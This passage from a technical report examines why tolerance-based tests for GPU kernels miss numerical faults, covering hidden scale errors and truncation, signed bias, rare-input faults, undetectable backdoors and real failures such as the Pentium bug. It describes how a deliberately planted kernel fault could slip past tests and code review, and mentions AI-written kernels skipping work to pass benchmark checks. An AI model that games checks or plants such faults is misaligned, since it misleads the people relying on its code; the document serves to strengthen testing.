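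A kernel could multiply every correct result by 1 + s before storing it. In bf16, rtol is 1.6% and the final rounding can add an error of up to 0.4%, so every element passes if s is at most about 1.2%. Between 1.2% and 1.6%, the outcome depends on how individual values round, and a large tensor will usually contain an element that fails.

Adding a constant to every output is harder to hide, because the tolerance is tightest for the smallest expected values. If some expected values are close to zero, the offset can't exceed atol, which is 0.00001 in all three formats. In bf16, this offset is only about 0.1% of an ulp for values between 1 and 2. It leaves most stored values unchanged and pushes about one in 780 up to the next representable number, so the average still moves by 0.00001. If no expected value is smaller than 1 in magnitude, a bf16 kernel can add about 0.012 to every output and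 still pass.

A third possibility is a final store that truncates. The kernel computes the right fp32 result and then drops the low bits when it should round to nearest. Truncation always errs by less than one ulp, and one ulp fits within the default tolerance in every format:

| Format | rtol | Largest scale error that always passes | Largest truncation error | Share of rtol used by truncation |
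|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.00013% | 0.00012% | 0.000012% | 9% |
| fp16 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.098% | 98% |
| bf16 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.78% | 49% |

The table leaves out atol, which allows much larger relative errors in small fp32 outputs. In fp16, the truncation error is only slightly below the tolerance, so a kernel that also had a noticeable error before the store would sometimes fail. In bf16, the truncation error is well within the tolerance, although it makes outputs 0.2% to 0.4% too small on average, depending on where they lie between powers of two. In Shi's experiments, the best of four fixed tolerances caught only 3 of 11 truncating stores seeded into Liger kernels.

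### Lower precision inside the kernel

Someone could also reduce the precision of an earlier step and leave the final store unchanged. This looks like an ordinary optimisation, because low precision is faster and developers often choose it.

The mildest change is an extra intermediate rounding. Each rounding to bf16 adds a relative error of at most 0.39%. If the later steps only multiply, the default bf16 tolerance allows three extra roundings besides the final store, and the default fp16 tolerance allows one extra rounding to fp16. In an fp32 kernel, rounding one intermediate value to bf16 can cause an error hundreds of times larger than the default tolerance allows for an output near 1.

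Later additions and subtractions can greatly increase the effect of an early rounding. Shi gives the example of multiplying 4,096 ones by the scalar 1 + 3·2^-9 and adding up the products. Rounding the scalar to bf16 changes it by 2^-9, and this error is repeated in all 4,096 products, so the total is off by exactly 8. An error model that treated the 4,096 errors as independent would allow only 1.42. The default bf16 tolerance would accept the error of 8, because it allows an error of 66 on the correct total of 4,120.

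Real kernels have had faults like this. Liger's LayerNorm kernel used to save each row's mean and reciprocal standard deviation in the input format instead of fp32. When Shi replayed the old version, the project's test missed the fault in all 20 runs. Another Liger kernel, which fuses a linear layer with a loss function, kept an intermediate projection in the input format. The project's test missed that fault in all 120 runs and wrongly failed the corrected kernel in 40.

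Lowering the precision of the accumulator has a larger effect, which grows with the length of the sum. A bf16 accumulator that adds 4,096 ones in sequence would return 256, because bf16 cannot represent 257, and almost any test would detect the error. An fp16 accumulator is more accurate. For 256 positive terms, the rule-of-thumb error √n·u is 0.8%, half of the bf16 rtol. The sum of squares in RMSNorm and the sum of exponentials in softmax both have positive terms. When the terms have mixed signs, some sums are close to zero, and the tolerance for those is little more than atol. The default test would then usually detect an fp16 accumulator, though a test with an atol of 0.02 might not.

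TF32 is a tensor-core format with the range of fp32 but only 11 significand bits, the same as fp16. A GPU can multiply fp32 matrices much faster if it first rounds the inputs to TF32. For sums of 4,096 products of random normal numbers, scaled so that the results are typically around 1, rounding the inputs to nearest in TF32 gives a typical error of about 0.0003. That is roughly 25 times the fp32 default allowance, so a test with the default tolerances fails, while a test with both tolerances set to 0.01 would pass easily.

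The default test can miss TF32 too if the reference also uses it. PyTorch has a setting that permits TF32 in fp32 matrix products. A reference with that setting on would round its inputs exactly as the kernel does, so the two outputs would agree closely and share the same error. Using TF32 makes no difference for bf16 and fp16 inputs, because TF32 can represent them exactly.

Approximate math functions are usually far more accurate than the tolerance requires. Shi bounds the relative error of Triton's fast fp32 exponential of z at (4 + 2|z|)·u. Softmax first subtracts the largest score in the row, so the arguments are never positive and the bound never exceeds about 2% of the error that the fp32 tolerance allows. An exponential 40 times less accurate would still pass in fp32, and one with an error of 1% would pass in bf16.

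Standard formulas can have large relative errors when outputs are small. Most implementations of GELU, an activation function, compute 0.5·z·(1 + tanh(…)), in which the 1 and the tanh nearly cancel when z is negative. Shi puts the resulting absolute error at about u·|z|. At z = −5 this is 3e-7, while the true value is only about −1.4e-6, so the result can be wrong by a fifth and be well inside atol. The reference can also be inexact. PyTorch's fp32 square root on a CPU missed the correctly rounded result on 17% of the 65,544 samples in Shi's calibration, although by less than one ulp.

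### Why the sign matters

The test takes the absolute value of each difference before comparing it with the allowance. A tensor in which every element is 0.3% too small therefore gets the same result as one in which half the elements are too small and half too large by 0.3%. The next operation in the network may produce very different outputs from the two tensors.

Suppose an operation adds n elements, each with an error of size e. If all the errors have the same sign, the total error is n·e. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically about √n·e. For 4,096 elements, these totals are 4,096e and 64e. When the elements are all positive, same-sign errors give the sum about the same relative error as a typical element, while independent errors typically give it about 1/64 of that.

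If a kernel stores 4,096 outputs spread evenly between 1 and 2 in bf16, rounding each to nearest, their sum is typically off by about 0.14. If it truncates instead, each output loses half an ulp on average and the sum is 16 too small. Truncation only doubles the largest error on any one element, from half an ulp to one, but it makes the error in the sum about 110 times as large.

If the next layer multiplies the elements by weights that add up to nearly zero, it also cancels most of a constant bias. A test of the mean signed error would reveal the bias, though correct kernels can have small biases too.

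### The Vancouver Stock Exchange index

The standard example of a tiny bias that accumulated is the Vancouver Stock Exchange index of the early 1980s. *Many a nickle makes a muckle* (Floyd, 1985), an unpublished note, quotes a *Toronto Star* article about it from 29 November 1983. The exchange calculated the index to four decimal places but kept only three, cutting off the last digit instead of rounding. After 22 months the index was 574.081 points below its correct value of 1,098.892, which puts it at 524.811.

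Floyd checked whether truncation could explain a loss this large. If the fourth decimal is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, cutting it off loses 0.00045 points on average. At that rate, losing a point a day, as the newspaper reported, takes about 2,200 updates a day, and the newspaper said there were often as many as 3,000. The whole shortfall corresponds to about 1.3 million updates.

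The newspaper's figures fit together only roughly. It reported a loss of 20 points a month, which would add up to 440 over 22 months, not 574. It also reported that after a year the index was at 725 when it should have been at 960, a gap of 235. The index must then have lost the other 339 points in ten months, which would take almost 3,800 updates a day at 20 trading days a month. Trading may have become busier, or the newspaper may have simplified its figures. Either way, truncation explains the direction of the error and its approximate size.

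With correct rounding, where ties go to the even digit, the errors would have had both signs and mostly cancelled, typically leaving the index wrong by only about a third of a point after 1.3 million updates. The common schoolbook rule, which always rounds a final 5 upward, would have made the index about 64 points too high. Under that rule, the errors from the other digits cancel, but the 5s add an average of 0.00005 points per update.

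A tolerance test would have passed the updates if it had checked each one separately. Truncation changes an update by at most 0.0009 points, and PyTorch's default fp32 tolerance allows 0.0013 at an index of 1,000. Every possible truncation passes until the index falls below about 685. The exchange's mistake became serious because each update started from the previous truncated result. If the exchange had recalculated the index from share prices every time, the error would never have exceeded 0.0009. Nievergelt (2000) retold the case for mathematics teachers.

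Neural networks also carry values forward this way, in the weights that training updates thousands of times and in the running state of a Mamba2 layer.

### When a bias does no harm

The damage a bias does depends on where it enters the network. Each transformer layer normalises its input and adds its output to a running total, so scale errors don't simply multiply from layer to layer. If they did, a 1% error in each of 80 layers would compound to a factor of 1.01^80, or about 2.2.

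If a whole row entering RMSNorm is 1% too large, so is the divisor, and the error cancels except for a small effect from ε. If only one layer's output is 1% too large, the error does not cancel completely, because the running total also contains the outputs of other layers. Normalisation corrects the overall size of the total but leaves that layer's output weighted 1% too heavily relative to the others.

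Adam, the most common optimiser for training neural networks, has a similar property. It keeps a running average m of each gradient and a running average v of its square, and it changes each weight in proportion to

m / (√v + ε).

If a faulty kernel makes every gradient 1% too large, m grows by 1% and so does √v. The update stays almost the same.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score in a row leaves the probabilities unchanged. Making every score 1% larger, however, increases those differences by 1%. For two scores that are 10 apart, this changes the ratio between their probabilities by a factor of e^0.1, or about 10%. A scale error that looks harmless can therefore be more serious before the softmax in an attention kernel than in the kernel's output.

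This makes it hard to predict harm from the size of an error alone. Two recent failures in language-model training show that very small rounding differences can ruin a run. Both were accidents that depended on conditions nobody had chosen, so they are not evidence that an attacker could produce the same effect on demand or control the result.

### The flash attention failure

For more than two years, people training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reported that FlashAttention in bf16 could suddenly make the loss explode after several thousand steps. Switching to standard attention or fp32 prevented it, but nobody knew why. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, October 2025) traced the failure to rounding errors with a consistent sign.

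They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on four A100 GPUs. To make the failure repeatable, they recorded the order of the training data in a run that had failed and reused that order in every later experiment. They could then change one part of the computation at a time and see whether the loss still exploded.

The researchers first suspected FlashAttention's tiling, but turning tiling off made no difference. Because the attention weights in the second layer were growing abnormally, they then used FlashAttention only in that layer, and training still failed. Training was stable when the second layer used standard attention and all the other layers used FlashAttention.

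The next experiments concerned δ, a quantity used in the backward pass. For each token, FlashAttention computes δ by multiplying the attention output O by its gradient, element by element, and adding up the products. A mathematically equivalent formula that does not use the stored O prevented the failure. So did computing O in fp32 and leaving everything else in bf16, even when only six of the twelve attention heads were changed. Finally, Qiu and Yao traced the failure to a single matrix product in the computation of O, and computing this product in fp32 stabilised training.

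Ordinary rounding errors in O should mostly cancel over many tokens and training steps. Qiu and Yao found two reasons why these did not.

One cause of the failure was in the structure of the gradients. The error in the gradient of the query weights is a sum over tokens, where each token contributes its error in δ multiplied by a matrix that depends on the token's inputs and attention pattern. In the failing model, these matrices were very similar across tokens and training steps, so the total error was close to one fixed matrix R multiplied by the sum of the errors in δ. Over the 100 steps the researchers examined before the failure, the cumulative sum of those errors was consistently positive. The updates therefore kept pushing the weights in the direction of R until the weights and activations grew out of control.

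The other reason was rounding. Attention subtracts the largest score in each row before applying the exponential, so the largest entry becomes exp(0) = 1. If two scores tie for the maximum, both entries are exactly 1. The kernel multiplies these entries by the corresponding rows of the value matrix V, which leaves the bf16 numbers in those rows unchanged. In the features that caused trouble, most of those numbers were negative.

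The sum of two negative bf16 numbers with the same exponent can need one more bit than bf16 has. When that extra bit is 1, the sum lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers. The tie rule would normally round about half of such sums up and half down. Here, the fp32 accumulator also contained small, mostly negative contributions from other tokens, which pushed the total slightly past the halfway point. The sum then rounded away from zero every time. When the extra bit was 0, rounding off the small contributions caused errors in the other direction, but these were too small to compensate.

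In one of their examples, the exact sum is about −4.70399. This is just past −4.703125, the halfway point between two adjacent bf16 numbers, so it correctly rounds to −4.71875. The error is −0.0148, just under half an ulp. The default bf16 tolerance at this magnitude is 0.075, five times the error. Any test that allows for an ordinary bf16 store would pass this element.

The output errors were mostly negative in features where the gradient was also negative, so the products of the two were positive and gave δ its consistent bias.

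The fix changes the number that softmax subtracts, but only in rows where the maximum occurs more than once. If the maximum is positive, the kernel subtracts a multiple of it, such as twice its value. If the maximum is negative, the kernel subtracts zero. Every exponential is then less than 1, so the products with V have varied low bits, and their rounding errors have both signs. In exact arithmetic the fix doesn't change the result, because subtracting the same number from every score in a row leaves softmax unchanged. With the fix, Qiu and Yao trained the small GPT-2 for 600,000 steps with each of two optimisers, and a larger version for 100,000 steps, without a loss explosion.

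This is good evidence that the direction of the error mattered, because the fix still stores the output in bf16 and leaves errors of ordinary size. Most of the earlier experiments removed the rounding error altogether, so they could not separate the effect of its size from the effect of its sign. Qiu and Yao also report that subtracting a small fixed constant from every score does not work, because it makes the entries round consistently in one direction and brings the bias back.

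The explanation is less certain for other models. Qiu and Yao saw tied maxima and similar matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, but they did not show that these features cause failures there. They also cite an earlier study in which roughly 10% of GPT-2 training runs diverged in pure bf16 and none did in TF32. It is not clear how many of those failures had the same cause.

### Training and inference that round differently

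Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it generate answers, scoring them, and making the better ones more likely. For speed, many systems use two programs with the same weights. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers, and a separate training program calculates each answer's probability and updates the model. The calculation assumes that both programs represent the same model. If they round differently, the answers come from a slightly different distribution than the one the training program is adjusting, which biases the gradient.

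Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, studied one source of the difference. If a step f is followed by a step g, and R stands for rounding to bf16, separate kernels and a fused kernel compute, respectively,

R(g(R(f(x)))) and R(g(f(x))).

Both are legitimate bf16 implementations. The only difference is one intermediate rounding of the kind calculated above.

The researchers first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with kernel fusion switched on or off in each program. Training was stable when both programs fused their kernels or neither did. When only one did, the model's accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. Turning fusion off in the inference engine stabilized one collapsing run even though it added roundings, so agreement between the programs mattered more than numerical accuracy.

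They then found three places where fusion removes roundings: the rotary embeddings (RoPE) together with any normalisation just before them, the SwiGLU layer, and the addition that precedes RMSNorm. The default inference engine fused these steps and the default training program did not. Ke and colleagues kept the intermediate values in fp32 in the training program and measured the average difference between the log-probabilities that the two programs gave to each generated token:

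| Steps kept in fp32 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00065 | 0.00074 | 0.00038 |
| RoPE | 0.00051 | 0.00072 | 0.00034 |
| SwiGLU | 0.00062 | 0.00076 | 0.00042 |
| Addition and RMSNorm | 0.00061 | 0.00075 | 0.00035 |
| All three | 0.00049 | 0.00068 | 0.00033 |

Keeping more precision in SwiGLU alone made the disagreement worse in both Qwen3 models. Aligning all three places reduced it by 9% to 25%.

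That modest reduction was enough to prevent the collapse. With each of the four models, accuracy under the default setup rose and then fell, while training with all three places aligned remained stable. Aligning only RoPE also prevented the collapse in every run, even for Qwen3-1.7B, where it reduced the average disagreement by just 3.4%. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places affect the training updates more than errors in others, but they have not shown why. Their experiments cover two sets of mathematics problems and one family of models.

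The small disagreement per token adds up over a whole answer. Answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged about 5,600 tokens. At 0.00065 per token, the log-probability of a whole answer differed by about 3.7 on average, or a factor of nearly 40 in probability. With all three places aligned, training was stable even though the factor was still about 15, so the size of the disagreement alone does not explain the collapse here either.

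An earlier paper, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), argued that bf16 rounding was the root cause of the mismatch and that using fp16 in both programs nearly eliminates it. Because fp16 is eight times more precise than bf16, implementation differences have less effect. The paper reports more stable training across several algorithms, model families and software frameworks. The later results suggest that "root cause" is too strong, because bf16 training was stable whenever the two programs rounded in the same places, which removes some of the disagreements that fp16 would make smaller.

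Other remedies do not change the rounding. *FP8-RL (2026)* describes importance sampling, which gives each answer or token more or less weight depending on how much its probability differs between the two programs. Qi and colleagues estimate that existing versions of this correction add about 25% to the compute needed for training.

A kernel test might detect the difference in RoPE, but a developer could easily dismiss the failure as a false alarm. In Shi's experiments, even correct bf16 rotary-embedding kernels failed under PyTorch's default tolerances, probably because of the same kind of extra rounding.

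Benchmark scores would not have revealed the problem either. Qi and colleagues tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions from a mathematics competition, with 32 answers per question and a limit of 32,000 tokens. It scored 62.4% in bf16, 63.1% in fp16 and 62.4% in fp32.

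## Large errors on rare inputs

A kernel can also be right on almost every input and badly wrong on a few. However tight the tolerance, a test can catch such a fault only if it includes one of those few inputs, because on all the others the kernel's output is as accurate as a correct kernel's.

Shi states this as a formal limit. An output is legal for a given input if some correct kernel could produce it. A test that never fails a correct kernel must accept every legal output, so it also passes a faulty kernel whose output on that input is legal. A fault can escape because the tolerance is too loose or because the input doesn't expose it, and a tighter tolerance helps only in the first case.

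The same limit affects measured detection rates. Shi made 79 copies of Liger kernels, each with one seeded fault, but left 24 out of the count because they matched the original bit for bit in every run. Many of these were probably harmless edits, but a copy with a real fault that appeared only on untested inputs would also have been left out.

### What a series of clean tests proves

Suppose a fault shows on a fraction p of the inputs that a test generates. One random input misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability

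(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

A fault that appears on one input in 1,000 has a 99.5% chance of going undetected in five random tests and a 37% chance of going undetected in 1,000.

The formula also limits how large p can be after n tests without a failure. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3. If p were larger than this, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call it the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 1,000 clean tests rule out any fault that shows on more than about 0.3% of the inputs. For the five random inputs that KernelBench uses, the approximation is too rough, and the exact formula gives 45%. Read the other way, the rule says that a tester needs about 3/p random inputs to have a 95% chance of finding a fault.

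The number of trials in a test depends on the fault. An activation function treats each element separately, so one call on a 4,096 × 4,096 tensor contains almost 17 million trials of a fault that depends only on the element's value. Five clean calls limit p to about one in 28 million. A fault that depends on the variance of a row gets only 4,096 trials per call. If the fault depends on the tensor's shape, the whole call is a single trial, and repeating it with the same shape adds no evidence. Counting compared elements can therefore overstate the evidence by a factor of millions.

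The bound also holds only for the distribution that produced the test inputs. About half of all finite bf16 numbers lie outside make_tensor's default range of −9 to 9. A test that uses this range would never reveal a fault confined to those numbers, however common they are in real use. The bound is even less reliable for a deliberate fault, because an attacker who can choose a deployed model's inputs can trigger the fault every time.

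### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 it became public that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. People call the fault the FDIV bug, after the chip's division instruction.

*The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) describes the Pentium's division method as long division in base 4, with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At each step the chip used the leading bits of the divisor and of the current remainder to look up the next digit in a table. It then subtracted that digit times the divisor and multiplied the remainder by 4. Five table entries held 0 instead of 2. A division that reached one of them was left with a remainder too large for any later digits to correct, so the rest of the quotient was wrong. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), 16 entries were missing, all because of one mathematical mistake in defining the table, but 11 of them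 have no effect.

If divisions had reached all 2,048 entries in the table equally often, about one lookup in 410 would have returned a wrong digit. But Edelman shows that a division can reach a bad entry only from the entry just below it, and only when the fifth to tenth places after the divisor's binary point are all 1s.

Intel published an analysis of the flaw, Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994). Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (1994) reports that Intel put the fraction of operand pairs that give an inaccurate result at 1.14 × 10^-10, or about one in nine billion. The results of more than a trillion test divisions were consistent with this figure. A trillion random divisions should contain about 114 errors, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 10%.

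A test would need about 26 billion random divisions to have a 95% chance of seeing the bug, by the rule of three. A million divisions would have had a one in 8,800 chance of finding it. A finished 100-MHz Pentium could do 26 billion divisions in about three hours at its peak rate. Intel's own testing found the bug in May or June 1994 (accounts differ), when the faulty chip was already on sale.

In a well-known example, the Pentium's answer to 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 is off by about six parts in 100,000. This error is seven times what PyTorch's default fp32 tolerance allows for a result of this size, so an ordinary tolerance test that included this division would have failed the chip.

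The argument over the bug was largely about which numbers real programs divide, since those numbers are not random. Tim Coe, a chip designer at another company, estimated that divisors just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 fail about once in 200,000 divisions, over 40,000 times the rate for random numbers. IBM pointed out that computing 4.1 − 1.1 can produce such a divisor, because rounding leaves the result slightly below 3. IBM estimated an overall failure rate of one in 100 million and suspended sales of Pentium computers. Gwennap considered that figure an extreme upper bound.

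Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt studied the bug independently and found error rates from one in 40 billion for perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand for vulnerable applications, according to Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*. Even if Intel's figure is correct, it is of little use to someone whose program often divides by 2.9999999.

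### Shapes that tests leave out

Kernel tests often use a few convenient sizes, typically powers of two. Many kernels need extra code only for other sizes.

A GPU kernel usually reads a row in blocks whose length is a power of two. If the row doesn't fill its last block, the kernel pads the empty positions with a value that should not affect the result. For softmax this value is −∞, because exp(−∞) is 0. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested a Triton softmax with a seeded fault that makes it pad with 0.

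Suppose a softmax kernel processes scores in blocks of four and wrongly pads a row of three scores with a 0. If the three scores are all 0, each probability should be 1/3, but the kernel counts the padding as a fourth score and returns 1/4. If they are all −8, the padding gets 99.9% of the probability. If they are all 8, the result is wrong by only 0.01%, which PyTorch's default fp16 and bf16 tolerances accept. The error doesn't occur when a row fills its blocks exactly, because there is no padding.

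The faulty kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with varied shapes, 6 of 10 with only boundary sizes such as 3, and 0 of 10 with only regular sizes such as 256. Ten passes alone would show only that the failure rate is probably below 26%, but because of how this fault works, the regular sizes would pass however often Sarkar repeated them. Based on the 13 failures in 30, five tests with varied shapes would miss the fault about 6% of the time.

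Sarkar's checker, which used varied shapes and a float64 reference, passed all 15 correct kernels in the study's full set and failed all nine faulty ones. Sarkar says that a benchmark-style test with a fixed shape passes all nine faulty kernels, but the fixed shape can't explain all nine passes. Five of the faults are gross errors that show at any size, such as a GELU without its factor of 0.5, so only a very loose tolerance could hide them.

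A companion study by Sarkar (2026), *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compared seven ways of generating inputs on 16 correct kernels and ten faulty ones. Each kernel ran eight times with each generator, which makes 80 faulty runs and 128 correct runs per row:

| Test inputs | Faulty runs that failed | Correct runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme and non-finite values | 99% | 94% |
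| 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or 0 | 94% | 73% |
| Boundary sizes (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, fp32 only | 74% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, fp16 only | 74% | 2% |
| Mixed sizes, the default | 71% | 0% |
| Regular sizes (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |

The test in the top row has a 99% detection rate, but the rate is not useful because the test also failed 94% of correct runs. Sarkar attributes these false alarms to a check that fails any output containing NaN, even if the reference returns the same NaN, and acknowledges that real detections cannot be separated from this effect in the data. PyTorch's assert_close also fails matching NaNs by default, so a developer who adds NaN inputs to a test has to change that setting.

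Tests with boundary sizes caught one of two softmax padding faults in every run and the other in 62% of runs, while tests with regular sizes never caught either. But small sizes are not always better. An attention kernel that omits the factor 1/√D, where D is the length of each query vector, failed 50% of runs with mixed sizes but only 25% with boundary sizes, probably because the factor is close to 1 when D is small and exactly 1 when D = 1.

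The corpus is small, and Sarkar wrote the faults by hand to imitate mistakes that language models are known to make. The overall gap between boundary and mixed sizes is five runs out of 80, which could be chance. The finding about padding is much more certain because it follows from how the kernels work.

### Extreme and non-finite values

A kernel that squares its inputs in fp16 handles 255 correctly but returns infinity for 256, because 256 squared is 65,536, just beyond the format's range. Random inputs between −9 and 9 never come near this limit.

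*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that uses AI agents to write kernels for a public benchmark. One kernel, the fastest so far for its problem, matched the reference on every benchmark shape but overflowed fp16 on the team's own stress inputs. The team replaced it with a safe version, and the speed fell from 1.62 times the benchmark's baseline to about 0.48 times.

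Infinities can also be legitimate inputs. Attention kernels often hide a position by setting its score to −∞. If every position in a row is hidden, softmax subtracts the row's maximum and computes −∞ − (−∞), which is NaN. A kernel needs a special case for such rows, and a test suite without a fully hidden row doesn't test it.

### The misplaced epsilon

RMSNorm multiplies each row by 1/√(ms + ε), where ms is the mean of the squared entries and ε is a small constant. Suppose a kernel adds ε after taking the root instead of before, and computes 1/(√ms + ε). With ε = 0.000001, the two formulas give these results:

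| Mean square | Correct factor | Faulty factor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999995 | 0.9999990 | 0.00005% |
| 0.000001 | 707 | 999 | 41% |
| 0.00000001 | 995 | 9,901 | 895% |

On an ordinary row, the difference is thousands of times smaller than the rounding error of a bf16 store, but when a row's numbers are very small, the output can be ten times too large. LayerNorm has the same weakness on nearly constant rows, because it divides by the standard deviation.

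More random tests would not help, because the chance that a row of 4,096 independent normal values with variance 1 has a mean square as low as 0.000001 is below 10^-11,000. Real data can contain such rows, for example ones that are almost entirely zeros.

Shi seeded three faults of this kind, and the results are the clearest evidence that a tighter test is not enough. Shi's checker missed all three on the main inputs. On near-degenerate rows, with a mean square or variance between ε/4 and 4ε, it detected every instance of the two faults in Liger kernels.

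### A compiler bug that depended on batch size

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that affected a deployed language model on rare inputs. The fault occurred on Google's TPUs and began with a mismatch in numerical precision.

A language model chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word, from a list of probabilities. Anthropic's models computed these probabilities in bf16, but the compiler moved some operations to fp32 for speed. The operations could then give different results for which token was most probable, and the program sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another bug.

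The other bug was in approximate top-k, a fast operation that finds the most probable tokens. It sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on a CPU.

Losing the most probable token is too large an error for any sensible tolerance to allow. But a test that ran top-k on its own with one batch size might have passed indefinitely, as might one that turned on debugging tools. Anthropic's evaluations also missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic investigated after users complained. It rolled the change back on the affected models and switched to an exact top-k, whose performance penalty had become acceptable.

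### Exhaustive testing and symbolic checks

For a function of one 16-bit number, a test can try all 65,536 possible inputs. One 32-bit number has 4.3 billion possible values, and a GPU can still practically test them all. Two 32-bit numbers have 2^64 combinations, which would take seven months to check at a trillion per second. A dot product of 64 pairs of bf16 numbers has 128 inputs of 16 bits each, or 2^2048 combinations, about 10^616.

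Knowing the algorithm can reduce the number of inputs to test. Exponents do not affect the Pentium bug, so only the significands of the two operands matter. In single precision there are 2^46 pairs of significands, which would take one Pentium about 320 days to test at its peak rate, or 320 Pentiums about one day.

A test that tries all 65,536 input values of an activation function in one tensor can still miss a fault that appears only at a certain position or tensor size, because it does not try every value at every position and size.

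Another approach is to check formulas instead of numbers. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) presents DIRIGO, a tool that runs a tensor program on symbols and compares the resulting formula at each output location with the reference. Each comparison covers many possible input values. The hypothesis in the title is that likely bugs show up for few input values but affect many output locations, as a wrong loop bound can.

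This is plausible for accidental errors but is a weaker argument against sabotage, since someone who plants a fault can try to confine it to a single location. The paper also notes that tensor programs generally have no data-dependent control flow. A reviewer who finds any in a simple kernel should therefore ask what it is for.

### Boundary sizes and secret seeds

Suppose a kernel with blocks of 128 fails only when the row length is one more than a multiple of 128. Random lengths trigger the fault once in 128 tests on average, so a 95% chance of finding it takes 382 tests. A tester who reads the block size in the source can test length 129 directly. William Kahan's division tester, which Edelman describes, similarly uses operands near the boundaries of the lookup table.

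Useful test sizes include 1, small primes, and each block or tile length, along with the sizes one below and one above it. Fuzzing, which generates many test cases automatically, can combine these with ordinary large sizes and several number formats. Near-zero rows, constant rows and values close to overflow need separate generators, because uniform random sampling almost never produces them.

Sarkar recommends using boundary sizes as the pass-or-fail test for every kernel, and testing extreme values only on kernels that have already failed or are under review. This limits false alarms until the NaN check is fixed. But it is backwards for catching deliberate faults, because a kernel that passes the routine test is the one that most needs testing on extreme values.

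Random tests also lose much of their value if the tester reuses a known seed, the number that determines the random sequence. A thousand runs with one seed all use the same set of inputs, which the kernel's author can find out. A kernel can then pass by handling only those inputs, as some kernels hard-coded to benchmark inputs do. If the tester draws a new seed after the author has submitted the kernel, the author can't tailor the code to the inputs, and the formula (1 − p)^n applies again. The seed should also determine the shapes, and the tester should record it to make failures reproducible.

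Keeping the seed secret does not make a rare trigger more common. If one random input in a billion triggers the fault, 1,000 tests drawn from a secret seed still have a 99.9999% chance of missing it.

### Branch coverage and code review

Branch coverage records which branches of a program the tests ran. If a kernel has a branch for rows longer than 100,000 and no test ran it, a developer can add a test or ask why the branch exists. This takes little effort and can reveal a special case that random inputs would take billions of tries to reach.

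But many rare faults have no branch of their own. A kernel with the misplaced epsilon runs the same instructions on every row, and the padding fault can be one wrong constant in a masked load. Pratt, whom Edelman quotes, made a related point about the Pentium, that engineers who believe a table entry is unreachable will not write a test for it. Full coverage of everything they consider reachable would therefore still leave the missing entries untested.

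Code review can find a fault without triggering it. A reviewer can ask why a kernel compares an input with an unusual constant, handles one batch size differently, or reads data that the operation doesn't need. This works best on short kernels with few special cases. The kernels in the study by Qu and colleagues have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and 94% contain inline code in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. Qu and colleagues say their agents write kernels faster than a person can audit them. Reviewing the source would also have missed the top-k bug, because the fault was in the compiler.

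### Undetectable backdoors in models

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so that no efficient test will find it.

The trainer of any classifier can add a component that checks whether the input carries a valid digital signature and changes the output if it does. Someone who can only query the model and does not have the signing key cannot efficiently find an input on which the altered model and the original differ.

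Another construction is hard to detect even for people who can read all the weights, but it applies only to particular kinds of model, including one built on random Fourier features. Training such a model starts by drawing random weights. The dishonest trainer draws them from an altered distribution that no efficient method can distinguish from the honest one, even with access to the training data.

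The result about queries applies to kernels that a tester can run but not read. If a trigger depends on a 128-bit secret, a trillion random tests have about a 3 × 10^-27 chance of finding it. But a kernel's source is usually available, and code that verifies a signature would look out of place in a softmax. The result about readable weights relies on numbers that are supposed to look random, whereas kernel source consists mostly of loops, addresses and constants whose purpose a reviewer can check, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor in readable source can be undetectable.

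A reviewer may also miss a hidden trigger. A long kernel, a large table of constants or a compiled file without source leaves much more room to hide one. A misplaced epsilon needs no trigger, and it looks like an ordinary mistake even in a short kernel.

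## Recorded cases of gamed checks and numerical sabotage

Most recorded cases of kernels that exploit a weak test come from language models that write GPU code. Nobody in these cases was trying to harm users. Benchmarks score kernels on passing a test and running fast, and the easiest way to run fast is to skip some of the work. These cases still matter for security because a test that accepts a careless shortcut would often accept a deliberate fault of the same kind.

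### How KernelBench checks a kernel

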